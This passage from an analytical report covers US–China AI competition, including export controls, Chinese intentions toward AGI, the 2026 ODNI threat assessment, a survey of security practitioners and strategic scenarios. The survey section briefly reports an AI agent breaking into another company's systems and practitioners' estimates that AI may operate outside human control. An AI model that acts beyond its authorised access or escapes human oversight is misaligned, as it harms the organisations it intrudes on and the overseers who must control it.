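American sellers are not neutral either. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop notes that prosecutors later charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Those charges are not convictions, but Nvidia gained from the sales and had little reason to look for smuggling. SemiAnalysis argues for stricter controls on memory, so its finding that memory is the bottleneck also suits its position. But China's conduct supports the finding. SemiAnalysis reports that Beijing asked Washington to relax the memory controls during trade talks.

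### From chips to capability

A country's stock of chips is a poor guide to how good its best model is. World Journal cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that China had 14 percent of America's AI computing power in 2025, or about one-seventh. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a country with one-seventh of the computing should need 2.8 halvings to catch up:

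> log₂(7) × 8 months ≈ 22 months

Even at five months per halving, the fast end of Epoch AI's range, the lag would be 14 months. Yet Chinese models trail by only three to eight months in most tests.

The calculation is wrong partly because it assumes that each country's best model gets the same share of the national total. A Chinese company needs enough chips for one large training run, and it can gather them even while the country as a whole runs short. It may also rent some abroad, or use smuggled ones that the estimate missed. Distillation lets a follower skip some of the computing that the leader had to do.

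More efficient training narrows the gap between Chinese and American companies only if the Chinese companies find improvements that Americans do not copy, or if extra computing brings the leader smaller and smaller gains. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can apply them to far more chips.

Developers have done little training on Ascends in particular. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, which is better suited to processing prompts than to training. Ascends are still useful for running models, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to them and runs its own service on them. The chip count is therefore a better guide to how many users, agents or military units China can supply with AI than to when China will match the best American model.

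### What would settle the argument over export controls

Supporters can cite Huawei's 4 percent share as proof that the controls work. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that the controls preserve America's economic and security advantages. Opponents can cite the growth of Huawei's AI chip revenue from $7.5 billion to an expected $12 billion while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to almost nothing. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out helped their Chinese competitors. Neither side would change its mind because of Huawei's share alone. If it were 20 percent, supporters could call for stricter enforcement and opponents could say the controls had failed.

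Both views may be partly right. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that export controls limit the computing available to Chinese developers but will probably strengthen parts of China's chip industry. If so, the disagreement is about whether limiting China's computing for several years is worth facing a stronger competitor later.

High grey-market prices don't necessarily show that US export controls are limiting China's supply of AI chips. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. But by then the US government was allowing H200 sales, and the Chinese government was restricting them. The price of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still bans, would be better evidence of the controls' effect, though it also rises with demand.

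Huawei's output after it runs out of foreign memory would be more informative. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it makes several million and they contain Samsung memory, that would point to smuggling. If they contain only Chinese parts, the case against export controls would be much stronger, but analysts would still have to judge how much of the growth would have happened without controls, since China wanted its own chip industry before 2022.

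The H200 policy could have been a more direct test. If Huang was right, Chinese companies would have bought H200s and cut their orders for Ascends. Supporters would have expected Chinese models to improve faster with the extra computing. Too few H200s have entered the mainland to test either prediction fairly. Beijing's refusal is still informative, because American sales can create dependence only if China accepts them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. World Journal reports that some of the Chinese regulators' superiors found the remark insulting, and that the regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

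## Judging whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2026 Chinese officials reportedly left about 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that computing power was his biggest constraint. Leaving the chips there would be strange for a government sprinting towards superintelligence. It would make more sense if the government expected a long contest and wanted to win it with Chinese chips, or if the officials who approve imports did not share Liang's goals.

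Each of these explanations goes with a different view of what China intends:

- **State race:** China's leaders expect AGI, and perhaps superintelligence, within years and are directing the country's resources to get there first.
- **Industry first:** Leaders and most companies want AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and are content to follow the best American models closely.
- **Mixed aims:** Founders want AGI, ministries want growth and control, the army wants better weapons, and nobody has made them agree.

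### Evidence for a state race

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces general AI through Chinese policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed theory for "general" AI among the research goals in its national AI plan. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 to explore new paths towards the technology. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Jamestown argues that Chinese leaders see adoption and frontier research as parts of one strategy, because adoption brings growth and public support while breakthroughs bring independence.

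Whether China appears to be racing to superintelligence depends largely on how one translates 通用人工智能. The phrase can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that does many kinds of task. The Politburo used it in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, the Party's newspaper soon explained that it meant general-purpose AI. The industry ministry then ran a funding round for "AGI", which it put on the same list as the metaverse. The round called for data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

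Jamestown also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech in which Xi did not use the term. And if adoption is part of the race, almost nothing China does with AI could be evidence against the argument. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning about Japan had the same weakness.

Evidence from 2026 is harder to attribute to translation. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model that finds security flaws, alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Still, the article suggests that people close to the leadership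 take very powerful AI seriously.

### Evidence for industry first

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the targets attached to that goal are economic. RAND reports that Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion by then and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. The State Council also wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030.

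The spending is similarly spread. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and algorithms. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

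How China uses its AI chips is better evidence of its intentions than how much its companies spend, since low spending may only reflect what they can afford. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners scattered them across small sites and left many underused. A government in a hurry to train one enormous model would presumably have put them in large clusters.

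China can concentrate its efforts when its leaders think something is urgent. Chan describes China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like" but reports no comparable drive for AGI.

### Evidence for mixed aims

The founders of several Chinese laboratories say they are racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company puts AGI ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) lists the steps he expects: agents this year, then models that keep learning, then AI that improves itself and helps people build better AI. He said DeepSeek trains models of their current size only because it lacks the computing power for larger ones.

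Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), announced in July 2026 that the company would concentrate on AGI instead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. Grand aims attract staff and investors, so founders have reason to talk this way. Giving up revenue would be stronger evidence that Tang means it, but so far he has mostly promised to do so.

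A company can also want AGI without expecting superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Tang may be an exception. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* describes his argument that if the number of running AGI systems grew tenfold a year, there could be 100 million after five years. He argues that together they would amount to superintelligence even if none was smarter than a person.

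CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes state institutes that hope to reach AGI differently, by letting AI learn from real surroundings with the Party's values built in. They are testing this approach in the city of Wuhan. The army's purchases look more practical. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers examined 343 of the army's AI contracts from 2020 and found that the largest group was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. Those contracts predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the army wants now.

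Different aims matter less when Beijing can impose its own, as it sometimes does. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed.

### The export rules of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies must already register exports of these technologies, but the licensing rules are still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten. Only four Chinese models had that many parameters, and the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that much computation.

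Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that some exports would be banned outright, including advanced agents for military use and AI with powerful hacking abilities.

These controls suggest that Beijing sees its best models as strategic assets, but the draft also allows for open models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. If officials hoped to reach superintelligence first and keep it to themselves, they would have good reason to stop companies giving away their best weights. How they treat the first very large open model after the rules take effect will be better evidence of their aims than the draft is.

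### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for questions like this one and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favoured belief and overlooking the rest.

An analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the important evidence, including things she would expect to see but does not. She puts them in a table and, taking one piece of evidence at a time, asks how well it fits each hypothesis. She gives no weight to evidence that fits them all. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. She checks whether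 the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and writes down what future events would change it.

Here is a small version for China:

| Evidence | State race | Industry first | Mixed aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of leading the world by 2030 | fits | fits | fits |
| Official documents on "general" AI | fits | fits | fits |
| Targets for adopting AI | fits | fits | fits |
| Army purchases | fits | fits | fits |
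| Open-weight releases so far | fits | fits | fits |
| Registration and licences for leading models | fits | fits | fits |
| Automatic licences proposed for open models | **against** | fits | fits |
| Founders putting AGI ahead of revenue | fits | **against** | fits |
| Chips scattered across small sites | **against** | fits | fits |
| Nvidia chips held up in Hong Kong | **against** | fits | fits |

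Six of the ten rows fit every hypothesis, including some of the most cited evidence. Adoption targets fit a state race because a country can pursue widespread adoption and superintelligence at the same time. Open weights also fit a state race, because a company that is behind reveals little to the leaders by releasing its models and gains users, reputation and staff. An analyst could collect another fifty policy documents and learn little about which hypothesis is true.

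The other four rows count most heavily against a state race. None of the rows count against mixed aims, partly because that hypothesis is so vague. If different people in China want different things, almost any behaviour fits.

Probabilities deal with this problem better than counting does. Suppose an analyst starts by giving each hypothesis an equal chance. She treats the two chip rows as one item, because the same policy could explain both, and then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. The numbers are invented:

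| Evidence | State race | Industry first | Mixed aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing does not steer chips to its best laboratories | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Founders put AGI ahead of revenue | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Automatic licences for open models | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| **Product of the three** | **0.048** | **0.126** | **0.245** |
| **Share of the total** | **11%** | **30%** | **58%** |

The 11 percent probability of a state race depends on the assumption that a racing government wants results within a few years. If Beijing instead expects a race that lasts decades and is won by the country with its own chip industry, holding back Nvidia's chips is consistent with racing. Changing the 20 percent in the table to 60 would raise the probability of a state race to 28 percent and lower industry first to 24 and mixed aims to 48. Much of the disagreement about China's intent may therefore be about how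 soon Chinese leaders expect AGI, and they have said almost nothing about that in public.

On this evidence, China's government is unlikely to be racing to superintelligence, although some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI as fast as their chips allow. That judgement deserves moderate confidence at most, because China might have a secret programme, though a large one would need enough chips that analysts could notice them missing from the market.

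ChinaTalk, which had reached a similar conclusion, wrote in early 2025 that it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public. By late 2026 the tone had changed, as *Qiushi*'s warning shows, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that policy on resources had not.

### Tests of the method

Intelligence agencies taught Heuer's method for years before anyone tested it properly, and the results have been disappointing. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

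In a companion paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined accuracy more closely by having analysts estimate the chances that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes. Analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who worked without it. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts.

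Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested a version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office had taught to intelligence staff. People who used it were not significantly less prone than a control group to confirmation bias, or to being swayed by the order in which they received information. In an earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), participants judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship *Iowa* in 1989. The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no experience as analysts.

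These experiments were small, and the tribe problem gave analysts the full list of hypotheses, whereas much of the difficulty with China is thinking of the right ones. If the table above had left out mixed aims, industry first would have come out well ahead, and nothing in the other columns would have revealed the mistake. The experiments don't show that listing alternatives is useless, but they suggest that completing a matrix doesn't by itself make its conclusion more trustworthy.

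A matrix is still useful to readers who want to challenge it. Someone who thinks Beijing expects a long race can see which rows to dispute. An agency that mainly wants accurate probabilities would do better to ask several analysts separately for their estimates, adjust each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 percent, and average the results.

There is less evidence on other techniques. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups produced more and better ideas when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An official who believes the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence would therefore learn more from a colleague who sincerely doubts it than from one assigned to argue against it. Few if any experiments have separately tested the key assumptions check, in which analysts list what they are taking for granted.

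### How Americans read China

American AI companies say they are building AGI, and many Americans assume Chinese leaders want the same. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race "powerful, yet misleading", but American commissions and think tanks cited fear of losing such a race when they urged the government to start a Manhattan Project for AGI. People who assume China wants AGI may also be tempted to translate 通用人工智能 as AGI wherever it appears.

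AI companies also benefit from the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. OpenAI told the White House that China was determined to overtake America by 2030. This is close to China's published goal, which is to lead in AI generally, but a reader could easily mistake it for a deadline for AGI.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. Much of their case is that China has no equivalent of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, and no cluster of 100,000 chips. That shows only that China is not racing in the American way. If the Wuhan researchers are right that AI can reach general intelligence by learning from the physical world, a serious Chinese effort might consist largely of robots and city services, which an American analyst would classify as adoption. Their approach may well fail, but its failure would not be evidence of what they intended.

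American Affairs points out that Americans judge the competition by test scores, data centres and the arrival date of AGI, and rarely measure their own country by what China emphasises, such as open models and use in industry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly said in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China could gain great influence by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere. But in the same article, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that China "very much" sees AI as a race. Both views can be true if the race is for economic power.

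### How Chinese officials and analysts read America

Most publicly available Chinese assessments of American AI strategy are official statements, which governments write to persuade as well as inform. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and America should keep its chip controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding back a rival.

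Chinese officials had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wanted to slow China down, and his company was about to sell shares to the public. But the officials may be making the opposite mistake from mirror imaging by assuming that Americans cannot mean what they say. Many American researchers worry about AI for reasons unrelated to China. Chinese regulators have published similar fears. In 2025, the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. An official who treats every American warning as a trick could miss a sincere offer to slow down together.

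In his July letter, Tang writes that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that models can train themselves. Z.ai plans to do that, so he may be projecting his own strategy onto them. Such clusters could also serve hundreds of millions of customers.

Some evidence supports Tang's description, however. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that by late 2026, 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would go to post-training, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. In much of this refinement stage, models learn from their own attempts at problems, as DeepSeek's R1 did. That is closer to what Tang describes than a data centre built only to answer questions would be, though it falls short of a model designing its successor.

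Ordinary Chinese readers may get a version of American thinking that leaves out the rivalry with China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that some Chinese outlets reproduced an essay by Amodei but cut its references to China, probably through self-censorship. Chinese media also paid less attention to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an American paper on deterrence between the two countries. Officials and specialists can read the originals, so this matters more for public opinion than for secret assessments.

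Chinese military writers are often harsher about their own army than foreigners are. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), the former US Army attaché Dennis Blasko describes official criticism of officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected, failings known as the "five incapables". Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts thought several technical problems could stop the army from making full use of AI.

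Such criticism may be exaggerated, because officers who describe a weakness can ask for money or training to fix it, much as the US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The criticism also doesn't show what China's leaders want. An army that doubts its officers' judgement might buy AI to replace some of that judgement, or might delay relying on AI until its officers know how to use it.

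## The 2026 threat assessment and what 111 practitioners believe

American intelligence agencies publish an unclassified summary of the main threats to the country each year, and it is the closest thing the public has to an official American judgement of Chinese AI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) came out in March. Its section on AI is about a page long, and only two sentences are mainly about China. The table sorts the statements most relevant to the competition, including one from the chapter on Asia.

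| Statement | Kind | Probability or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Armies have already used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts | Fact | None |
| China is spreading AI at home and abroad, using its talent, data, state money and foreign partnerships | Mostly fact | None |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Capability | None |
| China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 | Intent | None |
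| AI's effect on all industries will grow in the coming years | Forecast | None |
| China will speed up efforts to depend less on America for chips and AI | Forecast | "Likely" |

The statement about capability ranks China among America's rivals without specifying how far behind America it is. It would be true whether Chinese models trailed by a month or by five years, so it can't help an official judge how long a lead will last.

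The agencies are more exact about other subjects in the same document. They project that the missiles threatening the United States will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Historians may one day be able to check both statements, but to check the one about 2030 they would first have to decide what "global AI leader" means.

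The table has a probability word only in its least uncertain statement, the one about China's efforts to replace American chips. The word is "likely", which means 55 to 80 percent. That seems low, because China has been making those efforts for years. The judgement about China's aims is more disputable but has no probability word. The 2030 date matches China's 2017 plan, but that does not show whether the government is racing to AGI. ODNI's AI section does not mention AGI.

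### How the wording changed

The table compares the 2026 text with ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025) and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024).

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's aim in AI | AI is one of five priority technologies | A national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | To displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 |
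| Probability of that judgement | None | "Almost certainly" | None |
| The Chinese army and AI | Researching missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems | "Probably" plans to use language models for deception and fake news | Not in the AI section |
| Advanced chips | China will find it hard to make them well and in volume without the best equipment | Much the same | Making them at home is a priority for China |

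In 2025, "almost certainly" described how likely it was that China had such a strategy, not how likely the strategy was to work, though a hurried reader could confuse the two. The 2026 assessment dropped the phrase, perhaps because analysts became more certain or because an editor wanted a shorter sentence. The AI section does not explain the change, though ODNI's standards require it to.

Readers can also confuse the editions. The Cipher Brief attributed a "coordinated, national-level strategy" to the 2026 assessment, although that phrase is much closer to the 2025 text. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift towards treating technology as a contest between powers. Part of that shift is a matter of layout, since ODNI put its main passage on AI in the China chapter in 2025 and had a separate section on disruptive technology in 2024.

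Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the new text does not mention disinformation. A year earlier, ODNI described AI-generated news anchors that pro-China accounts used to stir up arguments among Americans. The AI section does not show whether analysts now think this threat is smaller.

An omission from the public text is weak evidence of what the agencies believe. The National Interest (2026) criticizes the 2026 assessment for hedging on specific hacking operations now under way. In 2025 ODNI named two Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon against critical infrastructure and Salt Typhoon against telecommunications companies. The 2026 section on hacking names neither, though the agencies surely still know about both. They may also have a secret estimate of the AI gap in months, with probabilities and confidence levels, since ODNI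 offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The assessment also deals mainly with the coming year, so a judgement about AGI in the 2030s would be outside its usual scope.

### What the practitioners expect

A September 2026 survey covers some questions that the public assessment leaves out. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute supported the work and has a position on the subject. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

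The respondents' median date for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 said AI would never get from AGI to superintelligence. Each respondent also gave an early year for a 10 percent chance and a late year for a 90 percent chance. Nineteen people put their three years in an impossible order, such as giving a later year for a 10 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance. Many of them probably misread the question, but their errors are still a reason to trust the ranges less than the medians.

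The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That is "unlikely" in ODNI's vocabulary. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 percent ("very unlikely") to 75 percent ("likely").

The finding soon became less accurate as people repeated it. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Another speaker said that 70 percent thought AI already made biological weapons a meaningfully greater risk. The actual figure was 33 percent, and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey.

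It is also unclear what "outside human control" means. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. If that counts, the event has already happened. If the phrase means that humanity permanently loses control of AI, 33 percent is alarming. Other answers suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind. While 87 percent gave loss of control at least a 10 percent chance within ten years, only 26 percent gave at least that chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

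Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. About 39 percent were confident they would, 39 percent were sceptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. Several added that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning. A plan to wait for clear signs and then respond therefore depends on the signs appearing and on the government being able to act on them, both of which many respondents doubt.

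### Who answered

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. About a third of the 350 people they invited took part, a much smaller share than in Friedman's survey of officials. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about its risks, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. Among their respondents, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

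Recruiting more people through the same networks would reduce random variation but leave the same slant. Sample size therefore can't prevent bias, though Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, describe it in a foreword as designed to avoid too much bias in either direction. The sample is also a poor guide to what intelligence analysts think, since only 21 percent of those with government experience had served in an intelligence agency.

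The survey shows that experienced people close to American policy hold these views and how widely they disagree, but not what share of American officials hold them. It also can't show whether the views are right, because nobody can score a forecast for 2032 yet. Officials in Friedman's experiment were badly overconfident on questions he could score.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the AGI dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. The groups may also have read the same forecasts and listened to the same company executives, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

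### When the risk exceeds the limit

Respondents were asked how likely the catastrophe described above was, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

That 61 percent combines about 25 people (45 percent) who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit and nine (16 percent) who chose the same range for both. If the nine had given exact numbers, they might have put the risk slightly above or below their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but fewer than half of the 56 clearly said so.

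The other 55 people did not give definite answers to both questions. The share of the whole sample who put the risk at or above their limit would have been 31 percent if all 55 had put it below, and 80 percent if all 55 had put it at or above. Uncertainty explains many of the missing answers, since 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The foreword compares the exercise to the physicist Arthur Compton's task in 1942 of judging the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate that risk from what they knew of nuclear reactions, but there is not yet a similar way to calculate the risk from AI.

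These people estimated the total risk from everyone's AI, including China's. Whether they think the United States should stop trying to lead in AI also depends on how much of that risk they think America could remove. To take invented numbers, suppose an official's limit is 2 percent, and she thinks the risk is 5 percent if America pursues leadership and 4 percent if it holds back while others carry on. Holding back would remove only one percentage point and leave the risk above her limit. If she thought that China would slow down too and that the risk would then fall to 1 percent, holding back would bring it within her limit. An official who considers Chinese developers more reckless than American ones might even see American leadership as a way to reduce the risk.

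The result is better evidence against pursuing leadership regardless of the risks. Only 2 percent of respondents strongly favoured speed over safety, and 27 percent leaned towards speed. Another 38 percent wanted a balance, and 32 percent favoured safety to some degree. In January 2026 the Pentagon had favoured speed more firmly in its AI strategy, which declared that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. Most respondents would probably not go that far.

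### Claims that officials cannot check

Many respondents wrote that the government has too few people who can judge AI for themselves. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", and others feared that companies could shape policy because officials relied on what the companies told them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help sort the written answers into themes, which they then checked themselves. They don't say how many people raised this theme.

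The complaint is too strong for models already on sale, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests on them. It is more convincing for unreleased models and for military work that public tests do not cover.

Respondents also thought that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. Officials who can't check the companies' claims have to trust or discount them, so some are likely to overestimate AI and others to underestimate it. Consistent with this, one respondent said the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others.

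### Who promoted the race with China?

Companies have made claims to officials about China as well as about their own models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim about China was only a sales pitch. No public evidence of such a project has since appeared.

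Companies have used the race to argue for different policies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they called for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI cited China in every proposal it sent the White House in 2025, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, but Nvidia called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Even if a race exists, that alone doesn't establish which of these policies would help America win.

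Officials have promoted the race too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments and companies both use the race as a reason not to regulate AI. At a 2025 summit in Paris, for example, Vice President Vance warned against both excessive regulation and authoritarian states that use stolen AI to strengthen their armies.

Some evidence counts against the view that industry sold Washington on the AI race. American defence circles noticed China's 2030 plan as soon as it was published in 2017. The Biden administration imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release brought AI wide public attention. Transformer cites reporting by Wired that traces the key work to a few officials and researchers, among them Jason Matheny, who later headed RAND. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales, and a trade group that represents Amazon,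 Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them, so industry was probably not simply writing the policy.

Those officials did have some ties to industry, however. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny had worked for the commission. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded RAND and CSET, where several of the officials had worked, and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer has little reason to exaggerate its own funder's role, so this evidence is more believable.

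Washington's belief in a race combines the claim that China is competing hard in AI with the claim that it is racing to AGI. Officials had good grounds of their own for the first claim, including a published plan and, later, Chinese models they could test. They had much weaker grounds for the second, which came more from companies such as OpenAI and from researchers who expected AGI soon and thought that whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage. The researchers may have had no commercial interest in the claim, but their expectations about AGI were not evidence of what China was doing.

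A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. An official could have asked whether Wang meant government money, military money or all investment, because which country is ahead depends on what is counted. The United States was far ahead in private investment in 2025.

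ODNI could make such checks easier by citing sources for its public judgements on AI. Readers can check the 2030 aim against China's own plan without relying on a company's word. But ODNI gives no source for ranking China as the most capable competitor, so readers cannot tell whether its analysts relied on government tests, secret reports or what American companies told them.

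## Eight possible worlds: choosing a strategy without knowing the future

Even an official with a good estimate of China's AI capabilities has to decide where money and chips should go before anyone knows how far the technology will advance. Practitioners in the September survey disagreed about whether superintelligence would arrive, and a policy designed for it could waste a great deal of money if it never does.

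In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman proposed a way to plan without settling that disagreement. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the government.

### Three questions and eight answers

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best models or waiting to imitate them. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

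| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Get there first and guard the technology |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a lead that nobody else shares |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defences, since others will soon have it too |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep innovating and get AI into wide use early |
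| 6 | No | Hard | No | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad faster than China |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

World 1 is close to an arms race. The government might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with emergency powers over industry. It might also have to choose between one central laboratory, which is easier to guard, and several competing ones, which might be faster. It would protect model weights from theft. It might also seek an agreement with China to hold back until safety work caught up, though neither side could easily check that the other was complying. If the United States won the race, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following.

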